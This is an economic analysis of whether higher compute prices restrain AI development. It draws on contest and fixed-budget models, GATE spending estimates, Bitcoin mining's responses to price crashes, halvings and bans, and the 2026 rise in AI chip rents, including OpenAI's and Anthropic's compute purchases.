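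These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of real labs. Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would put half their compute into research, so the model assumes fast racing and then explains it. The result about one lab acting alone depends less on the exact numbers. When one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that covers every lab.

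A higher price of compute can reduce training even when developers are racing. The racing argument explains why a developer would not cut back alone, but if everyone pays more, they can all buy less without any of them losing ground. In the contest model, spending stays constant as the price rises, so compute falls proportionally. Evidence that racing developers keep spending is therefore consistent with a price rise that shrinks their training runs.

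But smaller runs may not delay progress by much. In Gan's model, cutting the share of compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months. The delay is short because, in the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, and the labs' stock of compute doubles every six months whatever share they use for research.

A higher price also affects safety work, which uses the same chips. In a contest between two identical developers, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each divide its compute between making its system perform better and making it safer. A higher price leads developers to cut both. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by a factor c, safety changes by a factor of:

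c^(α − θ·β)

α measures how much compute adds to safety, β measures how much it adds to performance, and θ measures how much better performance reduces safety. A higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. If compute adds equally to safety and performance, this means a 1 percent gain in performance must reduce safety by more than 1 percent. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically. They fixed the set of developers in the race, so the model cannot predict whether a price rise would push weaker competitors out.

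### A developer with a fixed budget

Some developers would profit from more compute but cannot raise the money for it. If investors give such a developer a fixed budget M, it buys C = M ÷ p units of compute at price p. Doubling the price halves its compute and leaves its spending unchanged, as in the contest.

The contest model and the fixed-budget model make different predictions when something other than the price changes. If the prize doubles, developers in a contest double their spending, but a developer with a fixed budget buys no more compute until its investors provide more money. If lenders pull back, the developer with a fixed budget trains less even while compute is getting cheaper. Changes in the price alone therefore cannot show whether rivalry or finance determines how much a company spends.

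A developer's compute grows as chips improve even if its budget stays constant, though more slowly than at the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such developers catch up with those whose spending grows exponentially. On any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score on a fixed test, the gap eventually closes. On a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last forever.

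Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer on a constant budget could halve its models' error rate in about three years, and one whose compute grows fivefold a year could do so in about 20 months. Doubling the price of compute would delay the developer on a constant budget by a little under six months. That developer could stay in business if customers needed only a fixed level of quality, but it would lose customers who always wanted the most capable model.

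### When waiting pays

In all three models, developers know what compute will earn. In practice, they must commit money to chips and buildings before they know this, and they can recover little of it if demand is lower than expected, which makes waiting valuable.

Suppose a data center will turn out to be worth either $18 billion or $6 billion, with equal chances, so its expected value is $12 billion. A developer that ignored the option to wait would build at any cost below $12 billion. If it waits a year, it learns the data center's value and builds only if that value is $18 billion. At a cost of $8 billion, building now yields an expected profit of $4 billion, while waiting yields a 50 percent chance of a $10 billion profit a year later, worth about $4.5 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate. The developer should build at once only if the cost is below $7 billion. A price rise from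 $6.5 billion to $8 billion would therefore postpone a project that is still profitable on average.

Rivals can remove the reason to wait. If building a year late halves the value in the good case to $9 billion, waiting is worth less than $0.5 billion and the developer should build now. Waiting becomes more attractive again if latecomers can cheaply copy the leader. Epoch AI assumes that waiting keeps some of its value even in a race when it argues that investors will fund one tenfold increase at a time.

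### Why the largest estimates of optimal spending are doubtful

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which investment in compute lets AI do a growing share of human work. A single planner sets the world's investment to maximize people's consumption over time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner could justify enormous spending today.

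Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, do not take the figure literally. The same settings predict economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They tried two changes that should lower the estimate. Assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research barely changed the initial investment. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of human tasks lowered it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than actual investment. They could not identify the main reason for the gap, but mention future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and investors' caution as possible explanations. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

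GATE's simplifications also weaken the estimate. Epoch AI notes in its announcement that AI in the model can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. In the technical paper, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) explain that the model has a single planner instead of competing companies, so it leaves out rivalry and market power. It also produces no prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. Epoch AI adds that GATE does not fully account for the years it takes to build data centers and chip factories.

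If GATE were even roughly right, the price of compute would not be limiting spending now. Doubling the price might halve the best investment to $12.5 trillion, as in the simple model with b = 0.5, but that would still be far more than developers could raise. They would be like the developer with a fixed budget. The unexplained gap makes GATE weak evidence for this, and the other models do not depend on GATE.

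### What each model predicts

The table shows what each model predicts when the price of compute doubles and nothing else changes.

| Situation | Total spending | Total compute | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer weighing returns, b = 0.5 | Halves | Falls to a quarter | Falls if profits no longer cover fixed costs |
| Developer that has run out of new training data | Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged while training is still profitable |
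| Contest, price doubles for everyone | Unchanged | Halves | Unchanged, unless entry takes a lot of compute |
| Contest among three, price doubles for one | Falls by a quarter | Falls by a quarter | Falls from three to two |
| Fixed budgets | Unchanged | Halves | Falls if some can no longer afford a competitive run |
| Uncertain returns, little rivalry | Can fall to zero for a time | Can fall to zero for a time | Fewer until returns become clearer |

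## Did cost ever slow cryptocurrency mining?

Bitcoin mining is the closest real market to the contest model. Miners buy specialized chips and electricity to compete for a prize that none of them can enlarge, and anyone can estimate their total computing power from public records. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, called it "a perfect laboratory for models of industry dynamics". Miners have repeatedly switched off machines that cost more to run than they earned, but total computing power has still grown about a hundredfold since mid-2017, mostly because computing became cheaper.

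### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of its record of payments, and miners compete to add each new batch of payments, called a block. A miner attaches an arbitrary number to the block and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a threshold, the block is valid. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again. No method is faster than guessing, so a miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of all the guesses. The network's hash rate is the total number of guesses miners make each second.

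The first miner to find a valid block receives newly created coins plus the fees on the payments in it, and the others receive nothing. A small miner would rarely win alone, so most join pools that divide the winnings according to how much computing each member contributes. The number of new coins per block began at 50 in 2009. It halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years, and has been 3.125 since April 2024.

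Bitcoin's software aims for one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, it compares the time taken with the two-week target and adjusts the difficulty of finding a block. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) records two such adjustments. Miners took 15.4 days over one set of blocks in early November 2026, and difficulty fell 9.13 percent. They finished the next set in 13.0 days, and difficulty rose 7.61 percent. If miners doubled the number of machines, each guess would become half as likely to succeed once difficulty adjusted. The network would be harder to attack, but it would still produce about 144 blocks and 450 new coins a day.

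### Why miners enter until cost nears the reward

On 27 November 2026 a bitcoin sold for $59,864, and fees added 0.61 percent to the value of the 450 new coins issued each day. Miners worldwide therefore earned about $27.1 million a day (450 × $59,864 × 1.0061). Their combined hash rate was about 1,039 exahashes a second. An exahash is 10^18 guesses, or 1,000 petahashes, so a miner with one petahash a second earned about $26.10 a day.

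A recent machine, Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP, uses 13.5 kilowatts for each petahash a second, according to the specifications that Belov (2026) cites in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*. That comes to 324 kilowatt-hours a day and costs $16.20 at 5 cents each. The remaining $9.90 has to pay for the machine, the building and the staff. Suppose these cost exactly $9.90 a day. Every miner then breaks even, and nobody has a reason to join or leave. If they cost less, new miners join, difficulty rises and revenue per petahash falls until the profit is gone. The hash rate settles at:

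hash rate = total daily reward ÷ daily cost of one petahash a second

If electricity doubles to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the daily cost of running one petahash per second rises from $26.10 to $42.30, and the hash rate falls by 38 percent, to about 640 exahashes a second. As in the contest model, total spending doesn't change. Miners still spend $27.1 million a day and produce 450 coins.

When a contest has only a few rivals, their total spending stays below the prize. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) shows that free entry raises miners' total spending to the full reward if they all have the same costs. Ma, Gans and Tourky, in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, found that the difficulty adjustment does not reduce this spending. For a given reward, free entry alone determines how much miners spend, while difficulty determines only how long payments take to process.

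Real miners have different costs, so those with cheap power can make money while others only break even. J.P. Morgan's estimates, reported by Blockspace in *Bitcoin miners spent an estimated $2.1 billion on energy in Q3 2025*, put power costs at about $38,800 per coin for the mining company Cipher and about $67,700 for its competitor MARA. The $2.1 billion works out at about $51,000 for each new coin, when a coin sold for more than $100,000. Energy therefore accounted for less than half of the reward, and the rest went to equipment, overheads and profit. In the published version of their paper, Prat and Walter (2021) found that miners spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment and kept only a limited income.

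The same arithmetic explains why more efficient machines have not reduced Bitcoin's electricity use. A machine that needs half the power per guess makes mining cheaper, so miners add machines until costs match the reward again. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports a University of Cambridge study in which consumption rose 38 percent from an earlier estimate of 138 terawatt-hours a year, even though equipment had become more efficient.

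### Predicting the hash rate from the price of Bitcoin

Prat and Walter tested this reasoning by trying to predict the hash rate from the reward in dollars. In their model, miners buy machines only when the daily revenue from a unit of computing reaches a threshold. Each purchase raises difficulty and pushes revenue back down, so revenue never stays above the threshold. The threshold itself falls over time as machines improve. Mining chips can do nothing except mine, so owners cannot resell them for another use when the price of Bitcoin drops. The model assumes that they keep running, which gives a simple rule:

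hash rate today = the larger of yesterday's hash rate and (reward × computing per dollar ÷ starting threshold)

Prat and Walter estimated only two numbers for each period, the threshold and the speed at which machines improve. They then ran the model from the first day without correcting it along the way. It closely followed the long-run rise of the actual hash rate from April 2011 to January 2013 and from October 2014 to March 2017. When they fitted the model to only the early part of the second period, it still predicted the rest accurately. They could not run the same test on the first period, because the hash rate rose only at its beginning and end.

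The model ignores changes in the price of electricity because Prat and Walter judged them too small to matter beside the swings in the price of Bitcoin. That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves the response to power prices untested. The price of machines still has a large effect. From 2014 to 2017, the dollar reward grew about 21 percent a year, while the computing power a dollar of equipment could buy slightly more than doubled each year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper machines account for about four-fifths of the growth in hash rate that these two rates imply.

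### What happened when the price of Bitcoin crashed

A falling reward puts the same pressure on miners as a rising cost. Bitcoin's price fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to a little over $3,000 a year later. Mining difficulty still more than tripled between January and October 2018, because a new machine could earn back its cost. Difficulty then fell by about 30 percent in two months as the price dropped again, but it remained more than twice as high as at the start of the year.

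In 2022 Bitcoin's price fell by about two-thirds, from roughly $47,000 to $16,500, but mining difficulty rose by about 40 percent. Mining companies had ordered machines during the 2021 boom, and many arrived after it ended. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) explains that the price of a machine matters when a miner is deciding whether to buy it, but once the miner has paid, only running costs determine whether to switch it on. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept its machines running.

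Miners cut back further in the downturn that began in late 2025. By December, total expenses exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners that one industry publication tracked, and operators were switching machines off, Bloomberg reported in *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025). By late July 2026, mining difficulty was 19.9 percent below its November 2025 peak, which *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) ranks as the third-deepest fall since dedicated mining chips replaced graphics processors. The network's computing power then recovered to nearly 1,100 exahashes a second in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

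A sharper shock followed when Bitcoin fell below $41,000 on 5 December 2026, about half its price a month earlier, after the US National Security Agency urged faster encryption upgrades because of advances in AI (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* describes the warning). On 6 December, miners earned only $19.04 a day for each petahash per second of computing power. Belov calculated that, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an S21 XP still made 77 cents a day after paying for power, while the older S19K Pro lost about a dollar. The S21 XP breaks even on electricity at 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and the S19K Pro at 3.5 cents.

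In the survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, the median miner paid 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, which made up more than 80 percent of cash operating costs. At that price, a miner should switch off an S19K Pro but keep running the more efficient S21 XP. Costs therefore shut down the least efficient machines first, and computing power can fall much less than revenue. On 6 December, difficulty was expected to fall 6.59 percent, although revenue per petahash had fallen 27 percent in a week. That forecast probably understated the eventual response because it included blocks found before the worst of the crash.

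### What happened after each halving

Halvings are a cleaner test than crashes because Bitcoin's rules fix the reward cut in advance. If nothing else changed, halving the reward should eventually halve the hash rate. But after the first three halvings, the price of Bitcoin rose enough to more than offset the cut.

| Halving | Coins per block | Price at the halving | Price a year later | Dollar value of the new coins a year later, compared with before |
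|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 50 to 25 | about $12 | about $1,000 | about 40 times as high |
| July 2016 | 25 to 12.5 | about $650 | about $2,500 | about twice as high |
| May 2020 | 12.5 to 6.25 | about $8,600 | about $56,000 | about three times as high |
| April 2024 | 6.25 to 3.125 | about $64,000 | about $85,000 | about a third lower |

After the 2020 halving, Bitcoin's mining difficulty dropped about 15 percent within a month, then rose to a new record in July. After the 2024 halving, it dropped about 10 percent by early July and had passed its old record by the end of that month. Miners switched off their least efficient machines, as the theory predicts, but the pause lasted only two or three months.

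The 2024 halving is the most informative because bitcoin's price did not rise enough to make up for it. A year later, the reward was worth a third less in dollars than before the halving, yet difficulty was about 40 percent higher. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) puts the average hash rate at 778 exahashes a second in December 2024 and 1,048 a year later. Better machines made computing cheaper, and some owners may have accepted thin margins in the hope that the price would rise. The hash rate would probably have grown faster with the old reward, so the halving may have restrained mining without causing a lasting fall in the hash rate.

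### Bans, permits and a change of rules

Governments have also tried to limit mining directly. China banned it in mid-2021, and the global hash rate fell to 57 exahashes a second on 27 June. It had almost recovered by late December, at 194, and set a record of 248 in February 2022. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The June low exaggerates the loss, because single-day estimates depend on how lucky miners were that day. Mining difficulty, which reflects the average hash rate over about two weeks, fell by about 45 percent.

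The ban did not change the bitcoin reward, and mining difficulty fell 45 percent, so a machine anywhere else earned about 80 percent more bitcoin than before. This gave owners a strong reason to ship their equipment abroad. American mining capacity grew from 43 exahashes a second in August 2021 to 71 in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18 percent of the world's hash rate by August 2021, but power shortages and an internet shutdown then interrupted mining there, and the government raised taxes on miners.

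Some mining continued in China. The country's reported hash rate was almost zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent of the world total in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had disguised their location until they felt safer. The ban therefore moved or hid most of the computing, and the world's hash rate lost at least half a year of growth during a boom. The researchers also cited work suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

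New York took a narrower measure in November 2022, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuelled power plants that supply miners directly, and on permit renewals that would let such plants power more mining. Miners who bought electricity from the grid could carry on. So could Greenidge, whose gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake had prompted much of the debate, because it had applied to renew its permit before the law passed. New York had about a tenth of American mining at the end of 2021, or roughly 4 percent of the world's. Halting one kind of expansion there could hardly have noticeably affected the global hash rate, which roughly quadrupled between January 2022 and the end of 2024. The law may have stopped individual plants from reopening to serve miners, which was closer to its purpose.

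Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, made by far the deepest cut in electricity use. Its miners had been earning about 13,000 new coins a day, worth about $20 million. On 15 September 2022 the network changed its rules. People who want to add blocks now lock up coins as a deposit, and the software picks among them at random, with chances proportional to their deposits. Extra computing no longer improves anyone's chances, so electricity use fell by more than 99.9 percent. Developers had planned the switch for years, partly to save energy, and were not forced into it by a jump in power prices.

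Most of the machines had no equally good use elsewhere. Some owners moved to Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that still used mining, and its hash rate jumped on the day of the switch. The reward there was worth far less, so many soon left. After China's ban, by contrast, anyone who could run a machine in another country could still earn the full reward.

### Mining sites that now serve AI

Miners now also compete for power with buyers who can pay more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data center projects for Anthropic that lenders financed on the basis of future rent. Three belong to companies that started as Bitcoin miners. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner in New York will supply 378 megawatts to computer equipment, Hut 8's River Bend in Louisiana 245 and Cipher's Barber Lake in Texas 207. Together they make up 58 percent of the five projects' capacity. TeraWulf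 already mined Bitcoin at Lake Mariner, while the other two are newer sites developed for AI. In July 2026 TeraWulf signed another 20-year lease with Anthropic, worth about $19 billion, for a campus in Kentucky, as Chen (2026) reported in *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*.

Leasing a site for AI brings in much more than mining on it. At late November's prices, a megawatt of S21 XP machines earned about $706,000 a year and used $438,000 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving about $270,000 for everything else. At the hash price of 6 December, less than $80,000 was left. Hut 8's lease at River Bend is worth about $7 billion over 15 years, or $1.9 million a year for each megawatt. The tenant also supplies the chips and pays for the power. An AI data center costs far more to build than a mining hall. At River Bend, the project debt alone is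 about $13 million per megawatt. AI rent is still attractive because it is contracted for years ahead, while a miner's income can halve in a month.

Investors have noticed miners' move into AI. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* reports that shares in a basket of mining companies rose 56 percent in early 2026 while Bitcoin fell 17 percent. It also links the fall in mining difficulty to that move, but the lower price of Bitcoin would have caused some of the fall anyway, and the autumn recovery suggests that the move did not prevent miners from expanding. For a company with a scarce grid connection, the cost of mining now includes the rent it could have collected from an AI developer. This higher cost restrains whichever use earns less per megawatt, which at present is mining.

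### How far the comparison with AI goes

Electricity is a much smaller share of costs for AI developers than for miners. In the worked example it makes up 62 percent of a miner's total cost, so doubling its price cuts the hash rate by 38 percent. Cottier and colleagues put energy at 9 percent of the amortized cost of a frontier training run. If AI developers spent a fixed sum, as miners do, doubling the price of electricity would cut their compute by only about 8 percent. The price of chips, servers and networking would have to rise to restrain AI developers as much as expensive electricity restrains miners.

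More computing can enlarge the market for an AI model by making the model better, but it can't attract more customers for new bitcoins, whose number is capped by Bitcoin's rules. Miners also learn within days what a machine earns, while AI developers commit money years before they know the return.

Mining leaves no lasting product, so a miner who switches off for an afternoon loses only that afternoon's revenue. Miners in Texas regularly do so when power prices spike. An AI developer that pauses a training run leaves costly chips idle and delays a model that could earn money for months, so it has much more reason to keep going through a temporary rise in costs.

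Unlike cryptocurrency miners, AI developers can put their hardware to other uses. Miners keep running their chips through a crash because the chips have no other use, which is one reason the hash rate held up in 2022. AI chips can serve users, run experiments or be rented out, so a developer that expects little from its next run can stop training without leaving its chips idle. Training could therefore fall faster than mining did, even if the chips stayed in use.

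Location also matters less to miners, who need cheap power and an internet connection and can restart a machine in another country within weeks. Large AI clusters need specialized buildings that take a year or more to complete. If a country banned AI training, the work would probably take longer to move abroad than mining did after China's ban, unless developers could rent suitable existing data centers.

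Ethereum's switch away from mining has no close counterpart in AI. The people who ran its network could stop paying miners for computing by adopting new software. AI developers get their money from customers and investors, who will keep paying for better models as long as more compute produces them.

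## Have AI developers cut back when compute cost more?

The price of renting AI chips rose sharply in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic still spent several times as much on compute as they had in 2025. Cost has, however, restrained developers in less direct ways. Anthropic ordered too little capacity because it feared overspending, OpenAI withdrew a model that was very expensive to run, and several smaller companies gave up training frontier models.

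### The price rise of 2026

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. According to *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese market report from 中财网, cloud providers had sold all the capacity they normally rent out on demand by late June, and an order for 1,000 chips took 12 to 15 months to arrive.

Rents rose most for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. The B200's rent reached a record $6.11 an hour on 30 May and then fell, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落* (2026). It had risen again by November. Rents for older chips rose much less, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which uses figures from the data firm Silicon Data.

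| Chip and contract | Change in rent | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in general | Up about 30% | Early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| B200, by the hour | $2.63 to $5.10, up 94% | By June 2026 | 中财网 |
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 to $2.35, up 38% | By June 2026 | 中财网 |
| B200, by the hour | Up 28% | May to November 2026 | 钛媒体 |
| B200, one-year contract | Up 22% | May to November 2026 | 钛媒体 |
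| B200, two-year contract | Up 14% | May to November 2026 | 钛媒体 |

Prices rose less for long contracts than for short ones, so a developer that had planned ahead faced a smaller increase than one that needed chips immediately. Price levels also differ between indexes. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual deals with neoclouds, the newer and smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That 29 percent gap is about as large as the rise Epoch AI measured, so prices are comparable only within one index.

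Memory was one reason for the increase. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in AI chips, made up 63 percent of the cost of a chip's components in 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024. The share grew partly because newer chips carry more memory and partly because memory became more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose about 90 percent in a single quarter at the start of 2026. The three main suppliers had moved most of their production to AI and server products, and new factories will not add much before 2027 or 2028.

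Matsuoka also estimated that a long memory shortage would roughly double the price of a frontier training run in 2030. In his projection, a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, and the compute it uses grows 2.5 times a year. If hardware gets 25 percent cheaper per FLOP each year, the cost of a run grows about 1.9 times a year and reaches $18 billion in 2030. If scarce memory limits the improvement to 10 percent a year, the cost grows 2.25 times a year and reaches $38 billion. These are scenarios, and Matsuoka's growth rate for compute is only half the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

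The 2026 price rise is a poor natural experiment, because developers' own demand caused much of it. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. In the simple model of a developer without rivals, with b = 0.5, a 30 percent price rise on its own cuts compute by 41 percent, but a 30 percent rise in the value of AI to customers cancels the cut. Revenue rose by far more than 30 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), and Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Some of this growth came from having more compute to sell, so it overstates how much customers' demand rose, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

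### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. If each unit of compute had cost 30 percent more, triple the money would have bought only 2.3 times as much. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold, which implies that its average cost per unit was still falling. OpenAI probably got newer chips under contracts signed before prices rose.

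Anthropic had signed fewer of those contracts and had to buy at the higher prices. In May 2026 it leased part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had built to train its Grok models. xAI had merged into Elon Musk's SpaceX in February. Anthropic initially agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. At $15 billion a year, the lease alone cost more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025.

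For that money, Anthropic got about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $5.27 per chip-hour. A one-year contract for an H100 cost less than half as much in June. Some of the Colossus chips are better than an H100, which explains part of the difference, but Epoch AI also suspected a large premium. Anthropic then extended the deal several times. By November it was worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Anthropic's prospectus as reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

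Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. Short-term compute made up $5 billion of the third-quarter total, and compute and infrastructure grew from 48 to 58 percent of revenue in one quarter, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on the expensive short-term capacity.

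That explanation is only partly convincing. Anthropic's operating result fell by about $1.5 billion, from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but the quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The profit margin excluding such charges and stock pay is a better measure of the damage, and Nolan reports that it fell from 19 to 15 percent. On $17 billion of revenue, four points are worth about $700 million. Anthropic accepted the lower margin and kept buying compute. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports that its revenue had grown 1,127 percent in a year and its compute costs 382 percent.

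Customers felt the shortage before any of this new capacity arrived. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) describes how, in the spring, some of the heaviest users of AI models hit their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their workdays around when the limits reset. From 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, the busiest hours, Anthropic counted each request more heavily against a subscriber's allowance (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). OpenAI responded by promising to double its limits. After Anthropic leased Colossus, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, and dropped the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, according to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*.

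The shortage also affected training, but the known effect is small. Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Such scheduling delays work by hours. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI cancelled or shrank a training run in 2026 because chips became more expensive.

### Anthropic's fear of buying too much

Anthropic was short of compute partly because it had chosen to buy less than its rivals. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and was widely understood to mean OpenAI. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) includes both remarks. Amodei also said that there was "no hedge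 on earth" against overbuying, since a company that bought too much would go bankrupt if demand fell short. Axios reported that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk.

The reasoning resembles a standard problem for shops that must order stock before they know how much they will sell. Suppose a developer can commit now to compute at $1 a unit, or wait and buy whatever it still needs at a higher short-term price. Each committed unit that nobody uses wastes an amount w, here $1. Each unit that it has to buy late costs an extra amount e. The developer's expected cost is lowest when:

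chance that committed capacity covers all demand = e ÷ (e + w)

If short-term compute costs $1.50, which is $0.50 more than long-term compute, a developer spends least by committing to only enough capacity for a one-in-three chance of covering demand. If short-term compute costs $2, the developer should commit to enough for an even chance. A rise in short-term prices therefore encourages developers to sign more long-term contracts. The calculation assumes that short-term compute is always available, but it wasn't in the spring of 2026. When it is unavailable, a developer that runs short also loses customers, so committing to too little capacity costs more.

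In an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI argued that Anthropic had too little compute, which it called "a product constraint". OpenAI's data center capacity had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and it estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to have only 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The two companies' plans had diverged before the shortage. OpenAI had projected spending about $235 billion to train and run its models through 2028, while Anthropic expected to use its servers more efficiently, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*.

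OpenAI wrote the memo for its investors and had an interest in presenting its heavy spending as foresight. Its forecast for Anthropic was also soon out of date, as by May some outside analysts expected both companies to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. But the memo was right about the immediate shortage. Amodei later acknowledged that Anthropic had "planned for a world of 10x growth per year" but grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter (quoted by Audience Intelligence). Anthropic's revenue tripled in the quarter, which is equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year.

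Anthropic is the clearest case of a leading developer buying less compute because of what it might cost. It held back because it was uncertain about revenue, not because of the unit price. It made most of the relevant decisions before prices rose. The restraint lasted only months. In April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), and it agreed to the Colossus lease a few weeks later. Whether the shortage also delayed any of Anthropic's models is unknown.

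Anthropic's caution in ordering compute was not clearly a mistake. If short-term compute cost it 50% more than long-term compute, the premium on its $5 billion of third-quarter purchases was about $1.7 billion. Anthropic would have lost far more if it had ordered capacity for 80-fold growth and revenue had grown only tenfold. Axios reported that OpenAI's heavier spending had reduced investors' demand for OpenAI's shares.

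By November Anthropic was giving up some expensive capacity. It decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX offered the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price. SpaceX also cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported both changes, as summarized in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*.

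At those prices, the 50,000 chips would account for 6 to 8 percent of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX each month. Anthropic's filing describes a plan to replace short-term capacity with cheaper data centers of its own, so it was probably changing suppliers rather than planning to use less compute. Prices in the wider market were also inconclusive. In the same week, the implied rent of a B200 rose 4.7 percent while the rent of the more powerful B300 fell 5.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

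### Renting chips out instead of training on them

A company that owns its chips pays nothing extra when rents rise, but it gives up more rental income by training on them. This may be why xAI leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. That site held the equivalent of roughly 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 550,000 across xAI's two Colossus sites. SpaceX later leased capacity to Google as well.

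Cost is only one possible motive for the rental. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg account that xAI had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of connection delays and a mixture of incompatible chips. A cluster that works badly for training Grok can still be used to answer questions from Anthropic's users. Alderson adds that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted the revenue. He thinks the shortage, the share sale and xAI's skill at building data centers quickly all contributed.

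xAI did not give up on compute for itself. It planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, several times what it had leased out. When the press reported in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but he thought the opposite was more likely.

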